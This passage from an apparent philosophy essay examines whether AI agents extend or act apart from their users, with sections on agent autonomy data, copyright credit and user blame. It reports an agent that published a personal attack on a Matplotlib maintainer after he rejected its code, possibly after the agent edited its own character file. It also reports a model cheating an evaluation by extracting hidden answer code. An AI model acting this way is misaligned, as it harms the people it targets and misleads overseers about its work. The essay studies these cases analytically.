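Those figures put the supervised agent somewhere in the middle of the scale. They also show that a long chain of unsupervised steps isn't always a sign of weak control. Anthropic found that each instruction from an expert set off about twelve actions, compared with about five for a novice. Experts gave more precise instructions, so the agent could do more with each one, and their sessions succeeded more often. An expert who knows what she wants may direct the agent more firmly than a novice who approves each command without understanding it.

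An agent left running overnight is a clear case of delegation rather than extension. Its owner may have written careful instructions, but her thoughts during the night and the agent's actions don't affect each other. If the agent also adopts new aims as it runs, it is acting independently, at least with respect to those aims.

There is no definite point on this scale where a system stops being an extension. Someone might approve every command, then every tenth, then only the finished program, and no single change seems to make the difference. Hernández-Orallo and Vold admit that the lines are sometimes blurry. There are still clear cases on both sides, and a useful test is whether the person can redirect the work while it is under way. The test applies to a particular use of a product, not to the product itself.

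### How long agents work unattended

Agents mostly work alone for very short periods, at least in interactive use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to about 45 minutes in January 2026. These figures cover one company's product and predate several generations of models.

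Experienced users let the agent run without approving its individual actions in over 40 per cent of sessions, about twice the rate for new users. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of rounds compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as people moving from approving each step to watching and intervening. If so, experienced users are still coupled to the agent, but more loosely.

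Much larger numbers are in circulation, and most come from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it first estimates how long a human expert takes over each test task, then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. METR published its latest update in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), relying on a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

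The horizon measures how hard a task is and does not show that agents now work alone for a week. METR notes that agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) gives other reasons for caution. The horizon of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, was about 4 hours 49 minutes, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from under 2 hours to over 20. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. Nor does the horizon mean that people can safely delegate every shorter task, since some work is worth automating only if it succeeds at least 98 per cent of the time.

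The tests favour work that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and that its staff found none of them useful. Models also sometimes pass a test in ways nobody intended. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model in one task extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR found so much cheating that its measurement depended heavily on how it treated these cases. Someone who delegated such a task and saw only the result might think it had gone well.

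Results from ordinary work are more modest. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, and that they completed 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour tasks. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such company data to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do in practice. He is probably right about the present gap, though OpenAI's staff may also have given the agents harder work as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress.

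Whether AI agents extend a person's cognition may depend more on how many she runs at once than on how long their tasks are. A Russian account of OpenAI's report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), says that agents' working time rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day. By mid-October, more than two thirds of the researchers were running at least four agents at once, and over a tenth were running at least sixteen. Nobody can carry on a steady two-way exchange with sixteen programs, so a researcher running that many is managing delegated work, even if she is working closely with one of them.

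### The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives agents lasting memory and broad permissions. Willison (2026) describes the change as a response to an issue labelled "Good first issue", which suggested a minor speed improvement. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the library, rejected it. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new code, and that he had set this task aside so that beginners could learn from it.

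The agent then researched Shambaugh, published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, and replied to the rejection with a link to the post. It later posted an apology. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent. He also reports that, according to its record on GitHub, where the exchange took place, the agent was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in.

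The owner came forward anonymously about six days after the attack, and Shambaugh published the owner's explanation. The owner described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The owner had told it to find bugs, fix them, submit the fixes and keep a blog, so that it would not need to send messages. When it did report a maintainer's comment, the owner usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before it appeared. One line of the carelessly typed statement literally says that the owner did tell the agent what to say, but the context suggests a missing "not".

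A file called SOUL.md set out the agent's character. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down. It also included the line "Don't be an asshole." OpenClaw lets agents edit this file, and the owner did not know when the line about not standing down was added.

Nobody has independently confirmed any of this, and there are no logs beyond the public activity. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the attack without instruction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the owner directed or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a person was posing as an AI. He was the target of the attack, but his reasons are sensible. The research and the long posts came too fast for a person working by hand, and an agent that apologises and attacks nobody else would be of little use to a troll.

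If the owner's account is true, the agent was not an extension of the owner. There was almost no coupling between them, since the owner sent messages of five to ten words, had arranged to receive as few as possible in return, and learned of the attack only after it was public. The agent also does not seem to have improved any of the owner's thinking, because the owner had not been struggling to speed up Matplotlib. Nor can we easily say that the file held the owner's opinions as Otto's notebook held his beliefs, because an owner who cannot say where a line came from has hardly endorsed it.

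Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition also covers AI systems that a human extends. Saying that the owner extended the agent fits the case no better, because the agent would have lost very little if the owner had stopped writing.

It is more natural to call the agent a delegate. The owner gave it a job that included answering maintainers, and left it to work unsupervised. A human assistant told to deal with the post without asking about it would still be a delegate if he sent an abusive letter. But the owner never said where the agent's job ended. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, written by a bioethicist about this case, proposes that every agent should have an "authority envelope" specifying what it may do, to whom and under what constraints, and when it must stop or consult its owner. Rathbun's nearest equivalent was the instruction not to be an asshole, which the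 attack presumably violated.

The agent was a delegate in its coding and correspondence, but it acted independently when it attacked Shambaugh, because nobody had given it the aim of shaming a maintainer into accepting code. How independently it acted also depends on who wrote the combative lines in its file. If the owner wrote them, the attack was a foreseeable result of the owner's choices, even if nobody intended it. If the agent added them, some of the standards it acted on were not the owner's either. Shambaugh thinks the truth is somewhere in between. Either way, the owner started the agent and kept it running for days after the attack. That matters a good deal for who should be held responsible for the harm, but it does not make the agent part of anyone's thinking.

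The answer differs in the scenarios Shambaugh considers less likely. If the owner ordered the attack and the agent composed it, the owner delegated the writing and used the agent as a tool for harassment. If a person wrote the post in a chat session, trying out accusations and keeping the ones that stung, the language model may well have extended that person's thinking. Shambaugh says the distinction makes little difference to the people under attack, and he is surely right about that. But it matters to anyone who defends the agent's conduct as human action because AI extends human thinking. That defense depends on the chat-session scenario, which Shambaugh gives a one in twenty chance.

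## AI as a product of human language and creativity

Rathbun's owner barely directed the attack on Shambaugh, but the attack still had human sources. People have long written public accusations of prejudice, and a language model can learn the form from them. The human-origin claim therefore applies even when nobody is coupled to the system or gave it the aim it pursues. This breadth is part of the claim's appeal, but it is also a reason to ask how much we can learn about a system from the source of its words.

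### Experience stored in language

Archer and Wiltsche base their version, in *AI is not artificial*, on the work of Edmund Husserl, who founded phenomenology, the study of how things appear in experience. They describe someone looking at a car. As she walks around it, the shades of red and the contours keep changing, yet she sees one car throughout. Then she notices a scrape and stops. She now thinks of the car as a thing with properties, as red, smooth and damaged, and can say so. In their view, language expresses an order that was already there in perception, and did not create the division into things and properties.

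Husserl used the word "sedimentation" for the way an insight settles into words and formulas, so that later people can use it without working it out again. A surveyor can apply Pythagoras's theorem without being able to prove it. Archer and Wiltsche think that everyday words also preserve earlier experience. "Larger than", for instance, expresses a relation that people first encountered by seeing and handling things. A language model learns from a vast body of writing how such words go together, and so acquires much of the structure without the experience. Durt, Froese and Fuchs reached a similar view of the first chatbots, arguing that models can produce human-like text because common patterns of language use already contain much of its meaning.

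In their Microsoft essay, Archer and Wiltsche offer the same account to explain why models make things up. Experience keeps correcting what people believe, whereas a model, they say, extends patterns within text. They infer that models have a built-in limit on forming new ideas, and they also base the builders' responsibility on this account.

Archer and Wiltsche credit the basic argument to the philosopher Robert Sokolowski, whose essay "Natural and Artificial Intelligence" appeared in the 1988 *Artificial Intelligence* issue of *Daedalus*. Sokolowski pointed out that "artificial" has two senses. Artificial flowers only look like flowers, but artificial light really is light. Archer and Wiltsche's view is closer to the second sense, since they think AI is really intelligent and gets its intelligence from people.

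This is a good explanation of why a program that has never seen a car can write sensibly about cars. The contrast between people and models is weaker. When a coding agent runs a program and it crashes, the crash is evidence from outside the agent's text that its expectation was wrong, and the agent usually tries something else. Archer and Wiltsche could reply that the agent only receives an error message, which is more text. But a person who reads a thermometer through a window also learns about the weather from symbols. They would have to explain why her symbols connect her to the world and the agent's do not, presumably by pointing to everything else she has felt and seen.

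### Mirrors, collaborations and markets

Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, compares AI to a mirror in her 2024 book *The AI Mirror*. On her view, a chatbot's apparent thought is no more a second mind than a reflection is a second face. The mirror also distorts, because it favors the people who wrote the most. It reflects what they have already said, so a society that consults it about the future may just repeat its past. *Introducing Human-Centeredness in AI-Assisted Lexicography* (2026), a paper on dictionary-making, cites her argument that lived experience is too open-ended for any dataset to capture. A model can quickly list possible senses of a word, but in the paper's approach, an expert who knows the language community decides which of them are real.

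The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in a 2023 *New Yorker* essay, "There Is No A.I.", that the technology is best understood as a new form of social collaboration. In his view, a model combines people's work, and calling the result an intelligence hides those people. He therefore proposed what he calls data dignity. If someone asks for a film about talking cats in the style of an oil painting, the system should identify the painters, writers and voice actors who contributed most, and they should receive credit and perhaps payment.

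Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* that large models are best compared to print, markets and bureaucracies. A market price summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and each of them can act on it without knowing the rest. The summary is "lossy", meaning that it discards detail nobody can recover from it. Large models similarly summarise text and pictures, and they also let people rework the material, for instance by turning ornate prose into plain language. Someone who uses a model to help with a job application is dealing, through the machine, with thousands of earlier applicants. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, says that a cultural technology changes how ideas pass from one mind to another, as printing did. He considers language models more a new form of information retrieval than a kind of mind.

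These writers agree that AI's material comes from people, but they disagree about what the machine adds and what people should worry about. Suppose a chatbot gives a worried parent good advice about a feverish child. Archer and Wiltsche would call the advice intelligent and say that its intelligence derives from human experience. Vallor would call it a reflection and would want to know which parents and doctors the data left out. Lanier would want to find and reward the people whose writing made the advice possible. Farrell and colleagues would be more interested in who owns the system and what happens when millions of parents get advice this way.

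The market comparison is also relevant to controlling AI. Farrell and colleagues recall that central banks reduced the economy to a few variables and missed the instability that led to the 2008 crash. Societies brought earlier cultural and social technologies under partial control by adding institutions, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks.

Farrell and colleagues also say that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents, which perceive a changing world, act on it, revise their understanding of it and invent new goals. They accept that an artificial system could do all this one day. They were writing in March 2025, mostly about models that answer questions, and an AI agent that works overnight now does some of what they list. It might still fit their description of an agent poorly, but calling its model a cultural technology doesn't establish that.

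### Why origin does not settle status

Learning everything from human language does not by itself make an AI system an extension of humanity rather than a separate agent. Children learn to speak from their elders and absorb their stories, manners and prejudices along with the words, but people don't generally regard a grown woman as an extension of her parents.

A defender of the human-origin claim could reply that a child has more than language, including a body, experiences of her own, and needs that make some outcomes good or bad for her. These differences are real and may well be decisive, but they concern the present features of the child and the model rather than their origins. If a model had those features, its origin in human text would be no reason to deny that it was an agent. Nor would learning from a non-human source make a model an agent if it lacked them.

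*Beyond Epistemia* (2026) makes the comparison with children harder to dismiss. It follows a philosophical tradition which holds that distinctively human thought arose through signs and tools, rather than before them, as speech, writing and other techniques preserved what people did and passed it on. The paper places language models in this history of writing and describes them as neither human minds nor inert instruments. On this account, human thinking, like a language model, is partly a product of inherited signs.

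By contrast, *AI Is Evolving*, by Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, describes an experiment at Google that began with a "soup" of random strings, each 64 bytes long. A program repeatedly joined two strings, ran the result as code, separated them and put them back. After a few million interactions, strings appeared that copied themselves. People designed the simulation, but nobody wrote these self-copying strings, and they did not imitate human text. Their independence from human language is not a reason to praise or blame them.

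Agüera y Arcas and Manyika, both senior figures at Google, draw a different lesson from the success of language models. They think it shows that intelligence consists largely of predicting the future, including one's own actions, from past evidence. A system that learns to predict from human text would then be doing what brains do, but with material that other people produced. The facts about training data are compatible with both this view and Archer and Wiltsche's.

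In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) assigns all responsibility to humans without relying on where AI comes from. People who make claims take on commitments, and others can challenge them, demand reasons and penalise them if the reasons fail. A model's output enters this practice only when a person takes it up, and that person must then defend it. This would explain how children differ from chatbots, since people gradually admit children to the practice as they grow up. Fenoglio says that no behaviour, however capable, could show that a machine has the necessary standing, because standing is a position in relation to others, not an ability. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines such a position. If they could, human responsibility for AI would depend partly on how people choose to organise their practices, and very little on what the models were trained on.

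### What models learn from reward

The claim that AI is a product of human language and creativity is most accurate for the first stage of training, when the model learns from text that people wrote. A later stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the steps in the high-scoring attempts more likely. The model can therefore learn methods that nobody wrote down.

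How much people contribute depends on where the scores come from. Farrell and colleagues mention the tens of thousands of workers who rate models' answers, and they reasonably count these ratings as another human contribution. A program can also score an attempt by checking the answer to a sum or running a piece of code. People still choose the tasks and write the checks in these cases, but they do not supply the solution.

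The best-known case is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. It first learned from records of human games and then improved by playing against itself. Developers now train language models in roughly the same order. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, AlphaGo played a move that it calculated a human would choose about once in 10,000 times. Commentators thought the move was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game.

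It is harder to tell what reward has added to a language model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it had trained by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples of reasoning. Its score on an American high-school mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent. The model learned to write longer solutions and go back over its steps, and it sometimes mixed languages in the middle of an argument, which people rarely do when writing solutions. But in 2025 Yue and colleagues tested whether such training extends a model's reasoning by comparing several models before and after it. The trained versions did better when given one attempt at each problem, but the originals solved more problems when given a great many. This suggests that the training mostly made the models more likely to use good approaches that they could already find occasionally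 from what they had learned from text.

Both findings can be true. A habit that goes from very rare to regular is new behaviour in the ordinary sense, even if its components already existed. The important change for the human-origin claim is that the model now behaves as it does because the behaviour scored well, rather than because it resembles human writing. Scoring can also reward behaviour that nobody wanted, such as the kind of cheating that METR found in GPT-5.6 Sol. As developers use more of this kind of training, "AI is made out of us" becomes a less complete description, and the developers' choice of what to reward matters more.

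### Combining concepts in new ways

If Archer and Wiltsche are right that models only continue patterns that have settled into language, models should do well with familiar combinations of ideas and badly with new ones. The relevant ability is compositionality, which roughly means understanding a whole from its parts and how they fit together. Someone who understands "the dog chased the postman" can also understand "the postman chased the dog", even if she has never heard it. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) notes that the exact definition varies by discipline, and that researchers have traditionally used compositionality to explain human creativity in language and reasoning.

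Archer and Wiltsche's evidence is the "compositionality gap", a term Press and colleagues introduced in 2022 for a model's failure to combine facts it can state separately. A model might correctly answer when Justin Bieber was born and who won the Masters golf tournament that year, yet wrongly answer who won the Masters in the year of Bieber's birth. When the models could answer the parts of a question separately, they still got the combined question wrong about 40 per cent of the time. Larger versions of GPT-3, the OpenAI model they tested, recalled more facts, but the gap did not shrink. Archer and Wiltsche regard this pattern as "a structural boundary" and not simply an engineering limitation.

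The original study already gave a reason to doubt that. The gap narrowed when Press and colleagues had the models write out the intermediate questions and answer them in turn, which gave the models no new contact with the world. Some of the other failures Archer and Wiltsche mention are also out of date. In their popular essay, they say that a language model cannot explain why you can't push a ball through a wall, but current chatbots explain it easily.

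Farrell and colleagues make a more cautious prediction on statistical grounds. Training for good average performance favours common situations, so models should be least accurate where the data were sparse or the situation is new. *AI as Social Technology*, a follow-up by Farrell and Shalizi published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, adds that a model may give no sign that it has reached such a situation. This warning is useful to users and doesn't imply that there is anything models can never do.

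Mathematics has become the main test of the stronger prediction. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of difficult problems, the hardest tier of which is meant to resemble research. According to the Chinese outlet QbitAI, the best model solved about 5 per cent of that tier when the tier appeared in July 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version in September 2026. The problem writers already knew the answers, so the score shows skill at unfamiliar problems, not the discovery of new mathematics.

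The 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026, written by a model it has not released, bear more directly on discovery. The Next Web reported that they include a result about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function cannot lie, and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for a special class of geometric objects. Both subjects are central to modern mathematics. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and OpenAI says the others could contain errors. A successful check establishes that the conclusion follows from the formal statement, but mathematicians still have to confirm that this statement means what the manuscript claims and that nobody had proved it before.

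In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of these problems, explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers, which was helpful and a nearly perfect example of the information retrieval that Shalizi describes.

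If even a modest share of the new manuscripts hold up, the prediction will be hard to defend as Archer and Wiltsche state it. They could reply that the proofs only combine concepts mathematicians already had, but most human proofs do the same. "Genuinely new conceptual relations" would then have to mean something rarer, like inventing the idea of a limit, which hardly any people could do. The mathematical results are still compatible with a narrower version of the prediction. Programs can check proofs unusually easily, which makes proofs well suited to training by reward, so success with them is weak evidence about fields such as ethics or history, where no program can score the answers. Millière (2026) traces the wider dispute over language models to old disagreements about the nature of language and thought, which benchmark scores are unlikely to settle.

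### Who gets the credit

United States copyright law often gives no one credit for AI output, though it seems natural that some human should get credit if the output is made from human work. The candidates are the user who asked for it, the company that built the model, and the people whose work went into the training data.

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tried to register copyright in a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise", listing his program, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court agreed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a copyrighted work must have a human author. The court noted that the law measures copyright by the author's lifetime and provides for the author's heirs and signature, none of which a machine has. Thaler also argued that he was himself the author because he had built and used the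 program, but the court did not decide this because he had raised it too late. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026, which leaves the ruling in place without endorsing its reasoning.

Two months before the appeals court ruled, the Copyright Office concluded in the second part of its report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that writing a prompt does not, with present technology, give a person enough control to be the author of the output. One of its examples is a long prompt for a picture of a cat in a robe, reading the Sunday paper and smoking a pipe. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed or pose, and the system added a human hand holding the newspaper. Asking again until a good picture appears doesn't make the user its author either, because the Office regards that as rolling the dice again. A person can hold copyright in the parts she made herself that remain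 visible in the result, and in her selection, arrangement or alteration of the machine's material.

The day after that report appeared, the Office registered "A Single Piece of American Cheese", an image its maker had generated and then altered by replacing one region after another, choosing among the results. The registration covers his selection and arrangement. Jason Allen, by contrast, said he entered at least 624 prompts to make a prize-winning picture. The Office refused to register it unless he disclaimed the parts the system had generated, and he went to court.

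These decisions fit the distinction between extension and delegation fairly well. A person who shapes an image region by region is directing the work as it develops, and she gets some of the legal credit. If she only describes a picture and receives it, she has delegated the task, however long the description. The picture may then have no author, even though people built the system, trained it on human art and told it what to make. Copyright is an imperfect guide to credit in general, since it also exists to encourage people to produce work. People may also withhold credit for a user's good results while still blaming her for the bad ones.

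Developers have a claim to credit for a model, much as a piano maker has for a piano. Their claim to a particular output is weaker, and some do not assert it. OpenAI's terms of use assign the company's rights in the output, "if any", to the user. A developer's claim to an output is stronger when the company chose the problem, ran the model and checked the result, as OpenAI did with its manuscripts.

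Writers whose work is in the training data would seem to gain the most from the human-origin claim. But copyright protects a writer's expression, not her ideas or style, so it gives her no share in an output that merely draws on what the model learned from her. Authors' gains so far concern copying. In 2025 a federal judge held that Anthropic could lawfully train its models on books it had bought, but not keep a library of pirated ones. The company agreed to pay 1.5 billion dollars, or about 3,000 dollars a book, regardless of how much each book influenced the models' answers.

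Lanier's proposal would tie payment to influence. Farrell and Shalizi say that someone with access to both the model and its training texts can trace an output back to individual sources, so the idea is plausible. But access is a serious obstacle, because the companies own the models and often keep the texts secret. Farrell and colleagues note that distributors of information have always profited from getting it cheaply from the people who produce it, and they expect concentrated ownership to intensify the conflict between the two groups. Tracing would also work much better for some outputs than others. A picture in a living painter's style may draw heavily on her work, while a letter of condolence draws slightly on the writing of each of a vast number of people, most of whom nobody could find. A common fund would probably serve them better than individual payments.

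## What the user answers for

If an AI system became part of its user's mind, the user would seem to have to answer for what it does. In *Might artificial intelligence become part of the person*, Bublitz (2022) argues that AI can literally become part of a person, and that she then answers for its output to the same degree as for desires that arise from her unconscious. This conclusion is weaker than it first sounds, because people rarely blame someone for an ugly desire that crosses her mind unless she acts on it or encourages it.

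### Parts of a person and control over them

Suppose a woman has her first epileptic seizure at dinner, and her arm sweeps a neighbour's glass onto the floor. Her arm and the brain that moved it are part of her, but nobody thinks she is to blame, because she couldn't control the movement and had no reason to expect it. If she instead knocks the glass over with a walking stick because the neighbour has annoyed her, she is entirely to blame, although the stick is not part of her. In both cases, blame depends on her control and knowledge, not on whether the thing that hit the glass was part of her.

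Control can also be partial. Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, describe Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD who bullies his teammates to relieve tension during what they call anxiety seizures. He sometimes resists, with enormous effort. His coach praises him when he does and otherwise attributes the bullying to his condition. Ilari's anxiety is as much a part of him as anyone's, but the coach still excuses him to the extent that he can't control it.

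The best reply is that people can be responsible for acquiring a part and for keeping it. A woman who knows she has seizures, stops taking her medication and then drives is to blame if she loses consciousness and hits a cyclist, even though she had no control at that moment. This reply fits AI better than it fits an arm, because people don't choose to have arms. Someone who knows her AI writing assistant invents quotations and keeps putting its drafts into her reports is in much the same position as the driver.

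This reply explains most of what people want to say about careless users, but it applies equally well to things that are not part of anyone. If a man's dog has bitten a child and he lets it run loose again, he is to blame for the next bite, for the same reason as the driver. These people are responsible because of what they chose and what they knew when they chose it, so calling the dog or the assistant part of its owner doesn't help explain why they are to blame.

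Whether an AI system is part of its user might also matter if people answer for attitudes they never chose. Some philosophers think they do, because such attitudes express what people care about. One example is the indifference a man shows when he forgets a close friend's birthday. An AI system's output could then reflect badly on its user, even if she made no careless choice, if it expressed her values. The output of a model trained on years of her own letters might come close to that. A rude reply from an ordinary chatbot expresses very little of what she values, however much she relies on it. So even on this view, she would answer for the output because it expressed her values, and a system can be closely tied into someone's thinking without its output expressing her values.

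### The helmet and the planning assistant

A device can also change whether its user is a fitting target of blame at all. Telakivi and colleagues adapt three conditions for moral agency from the philosopher Kenneth Himma. A moral agent must be able to choose freely, able to use moral reasons to deliberate about what she ought to do, and both motivated and able to act on that deliberation. Each capacity comes in degrees, and a person may have it in one area of life and lack it in another. They imagine six AI extenders, three that help a person meet one of the conditions and three that get in the way.

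Riku, who has one of the helpful devices, cannot read other people's emotions. He often upsets people without noticing, and would behave differently if he knew. In such situations he fails the second condition, because he can't take into account a reaction he doesn't detect. He begins to wear a smart helmet that picks up emotional signs in faces, movements and tones of voice. Once he is used to using this information in his decisions, other people can hold him responsible in a class of situations where he previously had an excuse.

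The verdict seems right, and the knowledge condition explains it, since the helmet removed the ignorance that excused Riku. A friend whispering the same information in his ear would also have removed it, and Riku would not need to regard the friend as part of himself.

Reko has a busy job, children to drive around and old friends he neglects. He installs a planning assistant, connected to wearable devices, that arranges his day, suggests replies to messages and sometimes advises him to give up a task. After a while he feels he is no longer in charge. Telakivi and colleagues say that his choices come from the device rather than from his own will, so he fails the first condition.

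They also say that the device manipulates Reko, and their argument depends heavily on that word. Many people do what a secretary or a calendar tells them without losing the ability to choose. A better test is what Reko would do if the device advised him to skip a visit to his mother in hospital. If he would notice and refuse, he can still choose freely, and he is responsible for the days when he doesn't bother to choose. If he would skip the visit, he may have an excuse for that, though perhaps not for letting himself become so dependent on the device. Telakivi and colleagues agree that his choice to adopt it matters, and that blame depends on whether he knew the risks at the time. They add that this choice becomes less free when more of ordinary life requires the technology, as has happened with smartphones.

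They notice that people treat the helpful and harmful devices differently. People are happy to say that Riku with his helmet is a moral agent in a way that Riku alone was not. But they are reluctant to say that Reko with his assistant is a defective agent, and would say instead that Reko is a moral agent and the assistant is stopping him from acting as one. The helmet seems to be inside the agent and the assistant outside, although each man is just as closely tied to his device.

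Telakivi and colleagues explain this by distinguishing what belongs to a process of thinking from what belongs to an agent. A moral agent is whatever has the three capacities, so a device that helps supply one of them belongs to the agent, while a device that suppresses one is an outside influence. This holds even if a scientist studying the two men's thinking would describe both devices the same way.

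On this explanation, we have to know whether a person with a device meets the conditions for responsibility before we can say whether the device is part of the agent. The argument from extension to responsibility starts with whether the device is part of the agent, so this explanation doesn't support it. The explanation also lets people claim a device as part of themselves when it works and disown it when it fails. Suppose Riku's helmet works well for a year, then indicates that a grieving colleague is bored, and Riku makes a joke. It would be strange to say that the helmet was part of him until the day it failed. It is simpler to ask whether he had any reason to doubt it. He has an excuse if it had never been wrong before, but he should have been more careful if it had been malfunctioning all morning.

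### Who acts when a mind is extended

Thinking might extend into a device even if agency does not. Tomczyk (2023), in *The Locus of Agency in Extended Cognitive Systems*, accepts that Otto's memory may include his notebook, but argues that only the human part of such a system can be an autonomous agent. On her account, an autonomous agent experiences herself as the source of her actions, which requires consciousness. She borrows Chalmers's argument that consciousness requires information to be directly available for controlling a person's thought and behaviour as a whole. The notebook's contents are available only indirectly, because Otto has to read them first. She concludes that neither consciousness nor agency extends into the notebook.

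Suppose that Otto commits a crime and remembers it only because he wrote it down. If the agent who committed the crime was Otto together with his notebook, a court would apparently have to punish them both. Tomczyk sensibly answers that Otto made the decision and is the one to punish. She admits that awkward results like this give people a motive to look for arguments against extended agents but are not themselves arguments.

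Even if only the human can be to blame, she isn't necessarily to blame for everything the system does, as one of Tomczyk's own examples shows. A man steers a wheelchair through a device that reads his brain activity. He intends to turn left, but an error hands control to the device, which happens to turn left. Following the philosopher Myles Brand, Tomczyk holds that an action must have an intention as its immediate cause, and concludes that the turn was not the man's action. If the turn isn't his action even when it matches his intention, he is hardly to blame when the device turns right instead and hits someone, unless he knew it was prone to such errors.

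The experience of control is a poor guide in such cases. The man in the wheelchair would probably feel he had made the turn himself. Tomczyk treats this experience as essential to agency, and it may be, but people can evidently have it without the control that blame requires.

Defenders of extended minds hold that the things around a person can help make up her mental states, but they usually still judge behaviour one individual at a time. In *Artificial Intelligence in Extended Minds*, Heinrichs (2020) argues that combining these two ideas produces counterintuitive results, and that AI makes them visible but is not their only source. His subtitle names one of these results, the "intrapersonal diffusion of responsibility".

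Responsibility normally spreads out in groups, so when a committee makes a bad decision, each member can point to what the others contributed. A manager might reject a job applicant using an AI system that really is part of her mind, with the system supplying a score and the manager supplying her impression from the interview. If she and the system were two parties, people could discuss how much each contributed. If they are one extended person, either she bears all the responsibility, including for a score she had no hand in, or the responsibility is spread among her parts, one of which, the AI system, cannot be blamed. Tomczyk would avoid this problem by judging only the human being. Heinrichs thinks AI raises doubts about the theory of extended minds itself. The problem concerns blame more than compensation, since Heinrichs also notes that lack of control often does not limit liability,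 as when parents are liable for what their children do.

Clowes and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which who is at fault seems to depend on the choice of theory. Janet, a recruitment consultant, relies on an AI system so heavily that it meets the criteria for being part of her mind. The system turns out to discriminate by gender or ethnicity. If it was only a tool that influenced her, attention falls on the developer, who sold her software whose workings she couldn't inspect. If it was part of her mind, the biased decisions came from her own cognitive apparatus, and people normally answer for decisions produced that way.

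People can judge Janet without settling whether the system is part of her. They would want to know whether she had heard that such systems can discriminate, whether she could have compared the rejection rates of men and women, and whether she did. It would be odd if responsibility depended on a distinction that nobody could detect by watching her work. If it did, a developer could escape criticism by making its product so convenient that customers stopped noticing it.

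Clowes and colleagues cautiously conclude that some ethical concerns remain when we switch from one theory to the other. Telakivi and colleagues cite them for the stronger claim that the biggest questions about responsibility, autonomy, privacy and manipulation "do not change at all". Clowes and colleagues did not go that far, and their discussion of Janet suggests that they would resist the stronger claim. Still, it looks right about blame.

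### The duty to check

Whether Janet is to blame depends a good deal on whether she should have checked. But people stop noticing the tools they use well. A skilled carpenter attends to the nail and hardly thinks about the hammer. Philosophers call such a tool phenomenally transparent, whereas engineers call a system transparent when people can understand how it works. A chatbot can be transparent in the philosophers' sense even if its users have no idea how it works.

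The philosopher Michael Wheeler thinks this combination is dangerous. Naeem and Hauser (2024), in *Should We Discourage AI Extension?*, set out his warning and reply to it. AI systems make strange mistakes. An image recogniser, for example, may fail to recognise an obvious car in a picture that someone has altered to deceive it. A user who no longer notices the system has little defence against such mistakes, and they become her own false beliefs. In 2019 Wheeler therefore recommended designing these systems so that users always notice them. By 2021, according to Naeem and Hauser, he seemed to want a balance between going unnoticed and intruding, but did not explain how to find it.

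Naeem and Hauser reply with an imaginary device called EarSpeak, which tells blind users through an earpiece what is in front of them. An early version doesn't report closed doors. One user, Amna, keeps walking into them, so she has to pay constant attention and never stops noticing the device. Very unreliable tools are often too annoying to trust. Amna could also learn to rely on EarSpeak only when it speaks, which would give her a reliable way of using an unreliable device.

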